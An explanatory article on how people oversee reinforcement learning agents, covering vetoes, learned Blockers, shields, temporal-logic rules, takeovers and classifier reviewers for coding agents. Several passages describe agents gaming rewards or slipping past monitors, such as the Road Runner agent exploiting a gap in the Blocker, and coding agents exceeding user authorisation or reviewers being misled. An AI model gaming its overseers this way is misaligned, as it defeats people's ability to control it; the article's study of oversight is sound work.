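# Interfaces for human control of reinforcement learning agents, and their effect on safety and data efficiency

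## How reinforcement learning agents learn and where a person can act

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, improves its behaviour by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment changes, and it receives a *reward*, a number that rates the result. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play Go at a superhuman level and to control complicated robots.

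Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error, which often takes millions of trials, and some of the errors do damage once the agent controls a real robot arm, car or power grid instead of a simulated one. A person can reduce both the number of trials and the damage. They can stop single actions before the agent carries them out, take the controls for a while, write safety rules for a program to enforce, or specify the task itself as a formula or a small state machine. These methods require different work from the person, and one that makes the agent safer does not necessarily let it learn from less data.

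### States, actions and rewards

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that learns household chores while engineers move it between simulation, practice rooms and real houses, and step in when it might break something or hurt someone. Suppose this robot has to carry a laundry basket from the kitchen to the bedroom. The route takes three moves: to the landing, to the bedroom door, and through the door. There is an open staircase on the left of the landing.

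The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which has five parts, (S, A, T, R, γ):

- S is the set of states. One state is "on the landing, holding the basket".
- A is the set of actions, here forward, left and right.
- T gives the probability of each next state after an action. On a dry floor, "forward" from the landing always leads to the door. On a wet floor it might sometimes lead down the stairs.
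- R gives the reward. Say +10 for the move that delivers the basket, −1 for any other move, and −100 for a fall.
- γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. The robot does not know T at the start, so it has to find out what its actions do by taking them.

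The agent tries to maximise the expected *return*, the discounted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, the clean route from the kitchen has a return of −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may involve chance.

Many agents learn a policy indirectly, through *action values*. The value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. On a dry floor, the true value of "forward" on the landing is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. An agent with correct values for every state and action would pick the action with the highest value in each state.

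Q-learning is a way to find these values from experience. After each move the agent adjusts one entry in its table:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here s′ is the state the agent landed in, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose the robot's current estimate for "forward" on the landing is 2. It moves forward, receives −1 and arrives at the door, where its highest estimate so far is 6. This experience implies a value of −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4, which is 2.4 above the old estimate. With α = 0.5, the estimate rises by half that difference, to 3.2. The true value is 8, so the robot needs more passes through both the landing and the door before its estimates settle.

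Q-learning never estimates T, which makes it a *model-free* method. A *model-based* method also learns to predict how the environment will respond, and can then use those predictions to simulate actions. When a problem has too many states for a table, a neural network estimates the values or the policy.

### Why exploration costs data and causes accidents

The update rule turns experience into value estimates, but it does not determine which action to take next. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (section *Exploration and Exploitation*) describes how an agent can *exploit* what it has found, by taking the action with the highest estimate, or *explore*, by taking a different action to improve its estimates. A common compromise is the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise exploits.

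Exploration uses up data because most of the agent's attempts fail. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward only when it reaches its destination, so it has nothing to learn from until it first gets there. If the robot needs ten correct moves in a row and has three actions to choose from at each step, choosing at random will succeed about once in 59,000 attempts.

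Accidents have the same cause. Before the laundry robot has ever turned left on the landing, its estimate for that action is the table's initial value, say 0. When it turns left and falls, it receives −100. The episode ends, so there is no next-state value to add, and the estimate drops to 0 + 0.5 × (−100 − 0) = −50. The table therefore discourages the left turn only after the robot has fallen. A penalty of a million would have lowered the estimate further, but no sooner. If the robot keeps exploring, it will also keep falling. With ε = 0.1 and three actions, it will make about 33 more random left turns in its next thousand passes over the landing.

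Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that, without prior knowledge, a model-free agent will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one. They also tested how well a penalty alone prevents catastrophes in three Atari games, where they declared certain outcomes catastrophic. In Pong, the catastrophe was letting the paddle come close to the bottom of the screen. They made the Pong penalty larger than the most reward an agent could collect in an episode, so that causing a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. A person blocked the catastrophic actions at first, and after that only the penalty discouraged them. The agent mostly stayed out of the forbidden zone, but its catastrophe rate levelled off above zero. Saunders and colleagues attributed this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses what it learnt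 about situations it no longer meets, so the agent had to cause a catastrophe from time to time to relearn how bad it was.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, too severe a penalty may stop the agent from learning anything, and nobody can check whether the size of the penalty is right before running the algorithm.

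The argument applies only partly to model-based agents, because they can predict some dangers before they meet them. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a model-based agent that broke a speed limit in fewer than 2 of its 100 training episodes on a simulated running robot, far less often than the model-free agents it was compared with. The agent still committed some violations in a harder car-racing task, where it saw only images.

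OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks for this research, with the hope that a self-driving car could learn to avoid accidents without having to experience them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) states that an agent needs external knowledge to explore without ever visiting an undesirable state. This knowledge can come from a person, among other sources.

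### Measuring safety and data efficiency

An agent's safety during training is separate from its safety after training, and many comparisons of algorithms report only the latter. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting three numbers: the finished policy's performance at the task, its compliance with the safety limits, and the average cost over all of training. "Cost" here is a second signal, alongside the reward, that measures harm. An MDP with a cost signal and a limit d on it is a *constrained* MDP, in which the agent has to maximise its return while keeping its expected total cost at or below d.

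This limit applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still do the forbidden thing in some episodes. Saunders and colleagues use a stricter standard, that a safe agent never takes a catastrophic action from the first step of training. Alshiekh and colleagues likewise require the agent to satisfy a written safety rule throughout learning and execution. "Safe" in a paper's title may mean any of these.

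Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark of eight simulated tasks, show how much the final numbers can hide. They measure violation during training as the average excess over the limit, in units of the limit:

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max(\hat C(t)-d,\;0)\,dt$$

where Ĉ(t) is the cost per episode after t environment steps, and training runs from T₀ to T₁. A value of 0.5 means that the excess averaged half the permitted cost. Their companion measure, reward efficiency, is the area under the reward curve, scaled by the best final result among the methods compared. It is higher for a method that gets good early.

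Tomilin and colleagues report both measures for four algorithms. On a task where a simulated humanoid has to move forward under a speed limit, all four finished within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it along the way and the fourth barely learnt the task. P3O, the algorithm with the best average reward efficiency over the eight tasks, also had the worst violations on all but one of them. However, Tomilin and colleagues use the cost of evaluated episodes, which can differ from what Ray and colleagues want, a count of everything the agent did in training, including random exploration.

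Other work also shows that an agent can learn quickly without learning safely. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), a model-based algorithm with no safety mechanism was data-efficient but committed more safety violations than the version with one. Raising the penalty for unsafe states in the safer version reduced violations but slowed learning.

The term "after training" also needs qualifying, because an agent can behave differently with the control in place than without it. The Pong agent above caused no catastrophes while a person was blocking it, but it did cause them once the blocking stopped.

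Data efficiency depends on how few environment steps an agent needs to reach a given performance, not on computing time. Tomilin and colleagues ran two standard algorithms for 500 million steps each on the same simulated two-link arm. One took 13 minutes and the other 41. Each step represents 0.02 seconds of motion, so a physical arm would have to move for about 116 days without a break to complete as many steps as one of these runs. A fast simulator makes data quick to collect, but it doesn't help an agent that has to learn on the real machine.

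Human time is a third resource that training uses, and the amount needed can't be predicted from the other two. Saunders and colleagues had a person watch every frame for the first 4.5 hours of training, and estimated that some other Atari games would need years. At one decision per second, overseeing 100 million steps would take more than three years of continuous work. A method's *supervision burden* can be measured in hours of watching, interventions or answered questions, and papers do not always use the same measure.

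### Three channels between agent and environment

In the ordinary loop, the agent receives a state and a reward from the environment and returns an action. Abel and colleagues place a *protocol program* between the two, and everything they exchange passes through it. The program can take input from the person, the agent or both, and it controls what the agent and the environment each receive. A person can therefore act through the program by altering the state, the reward or the action.

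| Channel | What the person changes | On the laundry robot |
|---|---|---|
| States | What the agent observes | A simulated flat in place of the real one, or a plain "stairs on the left" signal in place of camera images |
| Actions | What reaches the environment | "Left" on the landing never reaches the wheels |
| Rewards | The score the agent receives | Extra points for moves towards the bedroom |

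A person can use one channel, any two, or all three, which gives seven families of methods. Evans, one of the scheme's inventors, places familiar techniques on the same diagram in the slides *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*: reward shaping, feature design, training in simulation, and *action pruning*, which removes bad actions as they come up. In practice, one intervention can use several channels. When a person vetoes a move in the scheme of Abel and colleagues, the agent also observes that it has stayed where it was and receives a large negative reward.

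A well-known problem with the reward channel is that an agent can collect rewards without completing its task. If the robot earns a point for every move towards the bedroom and loses nothing for moves away from it, it can collect points forever by going back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell published a solution in 1999, which Abel and colleagues include in their scheme. The designer gives each state a potential φ, and the agent receives an extra reward of γφ(s′) − φ(s) for moving from s to s′. Suppose the landing has potential 5, the door has potential 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The step forward earns 9 − 5 = 4, and the step back earns 4.5 − 10 = −5.5. Because the second reward is discounted by γ, the round trip earns 4 − 0.9 × 5.5 = −0.95, so the robot gains nothing by going back and forth. Extra rewards of this form leave the best policy unchanged.

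The scheme treats the agent as a black box, so one protocol works with any learning algorithm. It also means that the agent cannot send the person useful queries, and the person cannot tailor the advice to what the agent has already learned. Abel and colleagues tested the scheme with a pre-written program in place of a live human.

Other controls also act on the agent's actions or rewards. In a takeover, a person temporarily supplies the actions. A *shield*, a program computed from a written safety rule and a simplified model of the environment, filters the actions without anyone watching. A *reward machine* tracks progress through a task and gives the agent its rewards.

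### Writing rules about time

Shields and reward machines need rules with an exact meaning. These rules are built from *propositions*, statements about the current state that are either true or false, such as "the stair gate is closed". A *labelling function*, usually code that reads the state or the sensors, determines which propositions are true at each step. If it labels the gate incorrectly, even a correct rule will be applied to the wrong facts. The *trace* of a run is the sequence of propositions that are true at each step.

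*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a language for rules about traces. It has the usual "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), plus four operators for time:

- X p ("next"): p holds at the next step.
- G p ("always"): p holds at this step and every later one.
- F p ("eventually"): p holds at this step or some later one.
- p U q ("until"): q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that.

Jothimurugan and colleagues give a warehouse robot the rule F g ∧ G ¬o, which means it must eventually reach the goal and never touch an obstacle. Alshiekh and colleagues give a more complex formula, and the laundry robot can use one with the same structure. Let c mean "the stair gate is closed" and h mean "the robot has halted". X h means that h is true at the next step, so c ∨ X h holds if the gate is closed now or the robot is halted at the next step. G (c ∨ X h) requires this at every step, which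 gives the robot one step to stop after the gate opens.

Now take a run in which the gate opens at step 2 and someone closes it at step 4:

| Step | True propositions | c now? | h at next step? | c ∨ X h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | c | yes | no | holds |
| 1 | c | yes | no | holds |
| 2 | none | no | yes | holds |
| 3 | h | no | no | **fails** |
| 4 | c | yes | not needed | holds |

The run breaks the rule at step 3. The robot stopped in time, but it set off again at the step when the gate closed, and the formula required it to wait one step longer. Most people would probably call that run safe. This mistake in the formula is easy to make and hard to notice without a trace. A designer who considers the run safe can write G (c ∨ X (c ∨ h)) instead, which accepts either a closed gate or a halted robot at the next step.

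G (c ∨ X h) is a *safety specification*, meaning that any run that violates it does so within a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation. No finite part of a run can prove a violation of F "basket delivered", because the robot might still deliver the basket later. But if the robot has to deliver it within a fixed number of steps, those steps are enough to show whether it did.

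### Who counts as a non-expert

Papers on these interfaces often claim that non-experts can use them, but "non-expert" can mean at least three kinds of people, and an interface that suits one kind can be unusable for the others. The first is a machine learning engineer who regularly writes reward functions but has never seen an LTL formula. The second is a domain expert, such as a nurse or a plant operator, who knows what must not happen but cannot program. The third is a layperson with no training in logic, programming or the task.

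*MyoInteract* (2026), which presents a tool for training simulated users of computer interfaces by reinforcement learning, reports its participants' expertise separately for each skill. Of the 12 participants, 8 were novices in reinforcement learning and 9 in biomechanical modelling, but only 4 in cognitive modelling. At least four were therefore new to reinforcement learning but knew something about cognitive modelling, which makes them closer to domain experts than to laypeople.

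Other studies select participants for one kind of inexperience. The participants in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) had no training in logic, though they may have been able to program. They read and wrote queries in a version of LTL for finite traces through a purpose-built interface. *SkillComposer* (2026), a system for programming robots in ordinary language, recruited people with little or no experience of robotics or programming. One of their tasks was to have a robot feed a person in care, but the study does not show how a professional carer would fare with the system.

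An interface sometimes requires less expertise than its testers have. The overseers in the Atari experiments were two of the paper's authors, though they only had to recognise an imminent catastrophe and pick an action to avert it. Someone with no knowledge of machine learning could perhaps have done this just as well, but the experiment did not test that.

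## Vetoing single actions

A veto is the smallest intervention in the action channel. A person or program stops one proposed action before it reaches the environment, and the agent keeps control of everything else. Abel and colleagues set out a protocol for vetoes in 2017.

### The pruning protocol

Their example is a small grid with a goal worth +1, lava pits worth −200 and empty cells worth nothing. The agent stands next to a pit and chooses to move into it. The protocol runs like this:

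1. The agent proposes an action a in state s.
2. The person checks whether a is catastrophic in s. If it isn't, the action goes to the environment as usual.
3. If it is, the environment receives nothing. The agent gets back the same state s, as though it had bumped into a wall, with a reward of −200 or lower.
4. The agent learns from this and proposes again, until it picks an action that the person lets through.
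5. The program stores the pair (s, a). If the agent ever proposes a in s again, the program can block it without the person.

Suppose a person blocks the laundry robot's first left turn on the landing. The robot's estimate for "left" is 0, and its best estimate on the landing is 3.2, for "forward". Since the robot is still on the landing, the Q-learning update gives 0 + 0.5 × (−100 + 0.9 × 3.2 − 0) = −48.6. A real fall would have taken the estimate to −50, so the robot learns nearly the same estimate without falling. It can't distinguish the block from a fall, because the protocol doesn't report interventions to the agent. The protocol then uses the stored pair to block the 33 or so random left turns in the next thousand passes.

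The person can stop watching once the table contains every catastrophic pair. A pair enters the table only when the agent attempts it, so the person has to stay until the agent has attempted every catastrophic pair. A rare pair may take a very long time to come up, and the protocol includes no way for the person to know when the table is complete.

The protocol also assumes that the agent can pause while a person decides whether to veto its action, which a robot on a landing can do but a car at speed can't. Abel and colleagues point out that a slow car can brake just before an obstacle, but a person overseeing a fast car has to recognise the danger some time before the crash. At that point, the action they need to veto may look harmless.

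### How accurate the person has to be

Abel and colleagues also asked what happens if the person is slightly wrong about which actions are good. Suppose the person's estimate Q_H(s, a) of each action's value is off by at most β. Their rule blocks any action whose estimate is more than 2β below the best estimate in that state.

This rule never blocks the best action. At worst, the person's estimate for it is β too low and the estimate for some rival is β too high, which puts it 2β behind and still inside the margin. A bad action can survive too, but only if it isn't very bad. Writing Q* for the true values and a* for the best action, any action that survives satisfies

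$$Q^*(s,a)\;\ge\;Q_H(s,a)-\beta\;\ge\;\max_{a'}Q_H(s,a')-3\beta\;\ge\;Q^*(s,a^*)-4\beta$$

so no single choice costs the agent more than 4β.

Abel and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the value of the agent's whole policy can fall at most 4β below the optimum. Their proof doesn't establish this, and a small example contradicts it. The example has one state, two actions and γ = 0.99. Action A gives a reward of 1 per step, and B gives 0.8. Always choosing A is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Choosing B once and then always A is worth 0.8 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.8. With β = 0.05, the person might estimate these values as 99.95 and 99.85. The gap between the estimates is 0.1, exactly 2β, so the rule allows B.

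Choosing B once loses 0.2 in reward, which is 4β, consistent with the proof. But an agent that chooses B at every step collects 0.8/(1 − 0.99) = 80 and loses 20. In general, the loss over a run can reach 4β/(1 − γ), which is a hundred times 4β here. An agent that keeps learning would probably discover that A gives more reward, but the veto does not help it switch.

This matters less for preventing disasters, since a disaster is one very bad choice. In the lava grid, stepping into a pit is about 200 points worse than any other move, and the rule is certain to block it as long as 4β is smaller than that gap. The person's estimates could therefore be off by 40 points, even though the goal is worth only 1. Speeding up learning takes much finer knowledge of the task, because someone that inaccurate could prune almost nothing besides the lava and would give the agent little help in finding the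 goal.

### Two experiments without a human

Abel and colleagues tried the protocol on two toy problems. One, Catcher, is a simplified version of Pong in which the agent receives the game state directly instead of screen images. Catcher has no built-in catastrophes, so they set a speed limit for the paddle and a large negative reward for exceeding it. They ran 16 trials of 400,000 actions with Trust Region Policy Optimization, a leading algorithm at the time.

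The agent without the veto did far worse early on. It gradually learned to respect the limit and by the end performed almost as well as the protected agent, but its total return was about five times worse. Some of that gap arose because every speeding violation subtracted a large penalty from the score. The experiment therefore shows that the veto prevented heavily penalized mistakes, but not whether the protected agent got better at catching any sooner.

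In Taxi, the agent drives around a 10 × 10 grid, picks up a passenger and takes them to their destination. The veto blocked only one action, dropping the passenger off anywhere else, and the penalty was just −0.01 because this mistake is not dangerous. The veto was meant to reduce the number of states the agent has to explore. If the taxi can leave its passenger in any of the 100 cells, there are roughly 10,000 combinations of taxi and passenger positions. With the veto, the passenger is either at the starting point or in the taxi until delivery, which leaves about 200 combinations.

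Q-learning collected more reward with the veto than without it over the same number of episodes. The gain was much larger for R-MAX, a model-based algorithm that treats anything it hasn't tried enough as highly rewarding and therefore explores systematically. With most of the useless states out of reach, R-MAX effectively solved the task after a few episodes.

A program stood in for the human, checking each action against the speed limit in Catcher and following a fixed rule in Taxi. The experiments tested safety only in Catcher and speed of learning only in Taxi, so they don't show that one set of vetoes can improve both.

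### Replacing the person with a classifier

A table of blocked state-action pairs helps only if the agent meets exactly the same state again, which rarely happens when the state is a camera image. Abel and colleagues proposed training a classifier on the person's decisions instead. Saunders and colleagues built such a classifier the same year, and this time real people did the blocking.

During the 4.5 hours of human oversight, the game runs slowly enough for the person to react. When the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty. The program records every state and proposed action, with a label for whether the person blocked it. The game then pauses while a neural network, the *Blocker*, learns to predict those labels. Once trained, the Blocker replaces the person, and the agent trains at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

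The Blocker gives each proposed action a score and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold. Missing a catastrophe is much worse than blocking a harmless move, so Saunders and colleagues recommend starting with a very low threshold and raising it only until the agent can learn the game.

| Game | Declared catastrophe | What happens to a blocked action | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
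| Pong | Paddle close to the bottom of the screen | The paddle moves up instead | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | The same move goes through without "fire" | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on level 1 | The agent has to choose again | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

An agent without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The veto didn't seem to slow learning, and reward rose faster with it than for agents that Saunders and colleagues penalised but did not block. As in Catcher, that comparison probably overstates the veto's advantage, because the plotted rewards appear to include the penalties.

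In Pong, the Blocker also worked for agents it had never overseen. It stopped every catastrophe by agents with other network designs, by one with a different learning algorithm, and by one that Saunders and colleagues had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. One batch of human labels can therefore train a Blocker for several agents, at least when the catastrophe is as simple as a paddle near the edge of a screen.

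Road Runner was harder. The player is a bird that runs away from a coyote, and learning agents tend to learn to die at the right moment so they can repeat part of level 1, where points come more easily than on level 2. The agent could therefore gain points from any gap in the Blocker. The first version of the Blocker worked for 16 million frames. Then the agent began to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. That position looks unlike the rest of the game, which is presumably why the Blocker failed there, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

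Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of their 20,000 frames, then retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, a large improvement for so little work, but still about a hundred deaths in a million frames. An agent that explores at random and repeats whatever earns reward will keep reaching situations for which the person never gave the Blocker an example.

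The Blocker has to keep running after the person leaves at the end of the first phase. Saunders and colleagues found that the trained Pong agent still attempted a catastrophe about 12 times per thousand episodes. Making its choices deterministic didn't help. The attempts stopped only when they also switched off further learning, which they took as evidence that the agent kept forgetting what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten.

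The overseers needed no skill at the games because a player can avoid each of the three catastrophes at the last moment. Preventing the loss of a point in Pong would have required skill, because the decisive error can come hundreds of frames earlier.

### What a learned veto costs in human time

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time C as a product:

$$C = t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$$

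Here t_human is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N_cat is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe. In Pong, each judgement took 0.8 seconds, the Blocker needed 120 examples, and one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe, which comes to about 4.4 hours of human time.

A high ratio ρ can make the supervision time impractical. After 200,000 frames the Pong agent had learned to keep away from the forbidden zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the person had started with an agent that already behaved this way, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. An agent that quickly learns to avoid a danger provides few examples of it, so better data efficiency can increase the supervision burden.

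In Space Invaders, too, after a person had stopped the agent from shooting the left-hand barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and didn't go near the others for many episodes. Saunders and colleagues estimated that they would have needed 70 hours of labelling to see it shoot at every barrier. They avoided this by starting some episodes in the middle or on the right of the screen, which may be impossible with a real machine.

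The saving in human time is still large. In a 2018 summary, Saunders and colleagues report that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took four hours, and estimate that overseeing all 5 million frames would take 125 hours. At the same labelling rate, it would take 500 hours. The 125-hour figure would fit if a person had to judge only every fourth frame, which is how often that agent chose an action.

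"Trial without Error" (Saunders et al., 2017) estimates that in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and many ledges to fall from, an agent might need about 100 million frames to visit all the rooms with ledges. The paper concludes that a person would have to watch for at least a year, and that its method would not scale to such games. One remedy it lists is to call the person only when the agent gets close to danger or to something new. The program that decides when to call must then never overlook a new kind of catastrophe.

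### Asking first, and remembering accidents

Frye and Feige, in *Parenting* (2019), built an agent that asks before it acts in unfamiliar places. The agent moves on a grid. Before each step, it looks at the four neighbouring cells, counts how many times it has already asked about the same surroundings (f), and asks with probability p^f. With p = 0.5, it always asks the first time, half the time after one question, and a quarter of the time after two. With p = 0.99, it keeps asking almost every time.

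The agent asks the person to choose between two possible actions. The person can pick one, answer "either", or answer "neither" if both are too dangerous, and the agent then has to propose two more. The agent trains its policy directly to predict the person's choices, so it doesn't have to try a dangerous action to learn that the action is bad. It can also record what it does in familiar places and ask for a preference afterwards.

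Frye and Feige trained agents from scratch, 1,000 times per method, on a grid where the agent can fall into water:

| Method | Average falls before the best policy | Average number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | none |
| Preferences afterwards, no asking first | 47 | 51 |
| Asking first, p = 0.5 | 15 | 31 |
| Asking first, p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 |

Giving 49 answers is much less work than watching every frame for 4.5 hours. However, the answers came from a program that was always right, and the grid was tiny. A robot with a camera would have to recognize whether a scene is familiar, and it can get this wrong, much as the Blocker did at the top of the screen.

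Frye and Feige also addressed the concern that an agent this obedient may never outperform its teacher. Their agent shows gradually longer clips of its behaviour, so that the person can judge results without understanding the individual moves. In a garden grid, the teacher's own strategy watered about two plants per episode. The agent came close to the level of ordinary reinforcement learning, which watered more than five. It needed 1,000 questions at each of four clip lengths, even though each episode lasts only ten steps.

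*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) returns to a table of blocked actions, but the program adds an entry each time an agent does something catastrophic. The entry records the state and the action, and no agent that uses the table can repeat that action in that state. The program removes blocked actions from the agent's options rather than treating them as a bump into a wall.

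The test environment was a grid where lava appears in different cells from one episode to the next. The reward was 10 for reaching the goal and -1,000 for stepping into lava. Without the table, the same algorithm mostly learned to stand still, probably because it ran into the same lava more than once and learned to avoid moving. Of all the methods compared, only the agent with the table reached the best policy. A risk-averse algorithm made even fewer mistakes because it hardly ever moved. Ten agents sharing one table reached the best policy about ten times faster than ten agents with a table each.

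In this experiment, the veto improved both safety and data efficiency, at least compared with the same algorithm without it. However, every catastrophe has to happen once before the veto can prevent it. The agent also has to know which action caused the catastrophe, and here the environment reported that immediately. Shperberg and colleagues suggest that experts could identify the cause afterwards, as investigators do after plane crashes. People who know the domain would then analyse accidents instead of spending hours watching the agent.

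A table keeps every veto but does not generalise to new cases, while a classifier generalises but sometimes lets a catastrophe through. Recent work has mostly kept the classifier and changed how it is trained. *StepSafe* (2026) trains a monitor that checks every action of a tool-using agent before it runs. The training replays recorded runs and ends a replay when an unsafe action passes the last point at which an intervention could have prevented the harm. Warnings after the harm receive no reward, so the training encourages the monitor to intervene early. The Atari games did not require this because their catastrophes could be blocked at the last moment.

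Other successors ask people for more than a yes or no. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) adds people's reasons to their preferences. Saunders and colleagues had proposed such explanations earlier. In robotics, the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes methods that learn from the actions people take in the robot's place. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) lets the robot decide when to request this help, although it used a trained policy instead of a human expert.

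### Approval prompts in coding agents

The approval prompt in a coding agent is an everyday example of a per-action veto. A coding agent is a language model that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, and it asks for approval before running a command that could do damage. If the user refuses, the agent doesn't run the command and looks for another approach in the same session. This veto operates after training, and the user has to keep answering prompts for as long as they use the agent.

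Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. These rates alone don't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks.

To test attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced the text of one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. A classifier that judged the same commands blocked 89%. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer would, so the result may exaggerate how careless people are. Anthropic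 also sells the product and ran the comparison itself. Still, neither caveat easily explains the decline over a session, which suggests that a human veto becomes less reliable when almost every request is safe.

Frequent prompts also lead people to switch the veto off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, and about half of active command-line users have written a rule that approves commands in advance, often one broad enough to cover nearly any command.

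In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team subscribers. It works much like the Blocker, but it is a language model that applies written criteria rather than a network trained on one person's decisions. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the explanations can't sway it toward approval. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

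The threshold problem from the Atari games recurs here. Anthropic describes a quick filter that wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless commands, followed by a slower check that reduces this to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the slower check also raised the share of misses from 6.6% to 17%, or about nine cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. A request to clean up some code, for example, doesn't authorise overwriting its history. Anthropic concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

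OpenAI has built a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the reviewer's effect with 10,000 actions from use inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a *sandbox*, a restricted area where the agent may act freely. Without the reviewer, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused 7. In 4 of the refused cases the agent found a safer way to continue, so a person had to deal with only 3.

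The reviewer refused 90.3% of the actions in artificial test cases where the agent overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee. It checks only actions that leave the sandbox, so a harmful action inside the sandbox is not reviewed.

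## Taking over the controls during training

In a takeover, a person steers in the agent's place for a while, which prevents the accident and also shows the agent what to do instead. A veto only signals that an action was wrong. Taking over requires more skill than vetoing, because the person has to do the task themselves, starting from wherever the agent got stuck, while the overseers in the Atari experiments only had to see a catastrophe coming.

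### The takeover loop

Suppose the laundry robot turns towards the stairs, and a person with a joystick steers it to the bedroom door and lets go. Each step of the run follows the same loop:

1. The agent proposes an action in the current state.
2. A *gate* decides who is in control. Usually the gate is the person, who can step in at any time.
3. The environment receives the person's action during a takeover and the agent's action otherwise.
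4. The program stores the step, and the learner keeps updating the policy from the stored steps.

Systems differ mostly in how they decide when a person takes over and in what they store. In ThriftyDAgger (2021), for example, the robot requests help when a state looks new or risky. The simplest systems store only the state and the person's action. OHP-RL (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a method for training robot arms, also stores the action the robot had proposed, so the data includes what the person rejected. HIL-SERL (2025), a robot-training system that later studies often use as a baseline, stores each correction twice, once with the recorded demonstrations and once with the rest of the robot's experience. The learner samples from both collections, so even a rare correction comes up often in training.

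Takeovers address a weakness of recorded demonstrations. An agent that has only imitated recordings makes a small error, reaches a state that the recordings don't cover, and makes a larger one. DAgger (2011) dealt with this by having an expert give the right action in states that the learner itself had reached. HG-DAgger (2019) let the expert decide when to take control.

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows the weakness of imitating recorded driving. An agent that imitated 20,000 steps of recorded human driving completed none of its test drives. An agent that imitated people's takeovers completed 23% of them with only 5,200 human steps.

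### Four ways to learn from one correction

Suppose the robot on the landing proposed "left" and the person steered it forward. A learner can use this in several ways.

HG-DAgger trains the agent to imitate the person's correction, which makes "forward" more probable on the landing. The method needs no reward, but the agent also copies the person's hesitations and mistakes, and the training has no signal for outperforming the person.

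RLIF (2024) uses only the fact that the person took over, not what they did afterwards. It treats the start of the takeover as a negative reward, which lowers the estimate for "left" on the landing, much as a fall would. The person can drive poorly without misleading the learner. Their timing matters more, because a late takeover penalises an action that came after the real mistake.

Proxy Value Propagation (2023) turns the correction into action values. The learner gives the person's action a high value and the rejected action a low one, say +1 and −1. The usual update then spreads these values to other states. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no reward, the step from the kitchen to the landing gets a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, even though nobody intervened in the kitchen.

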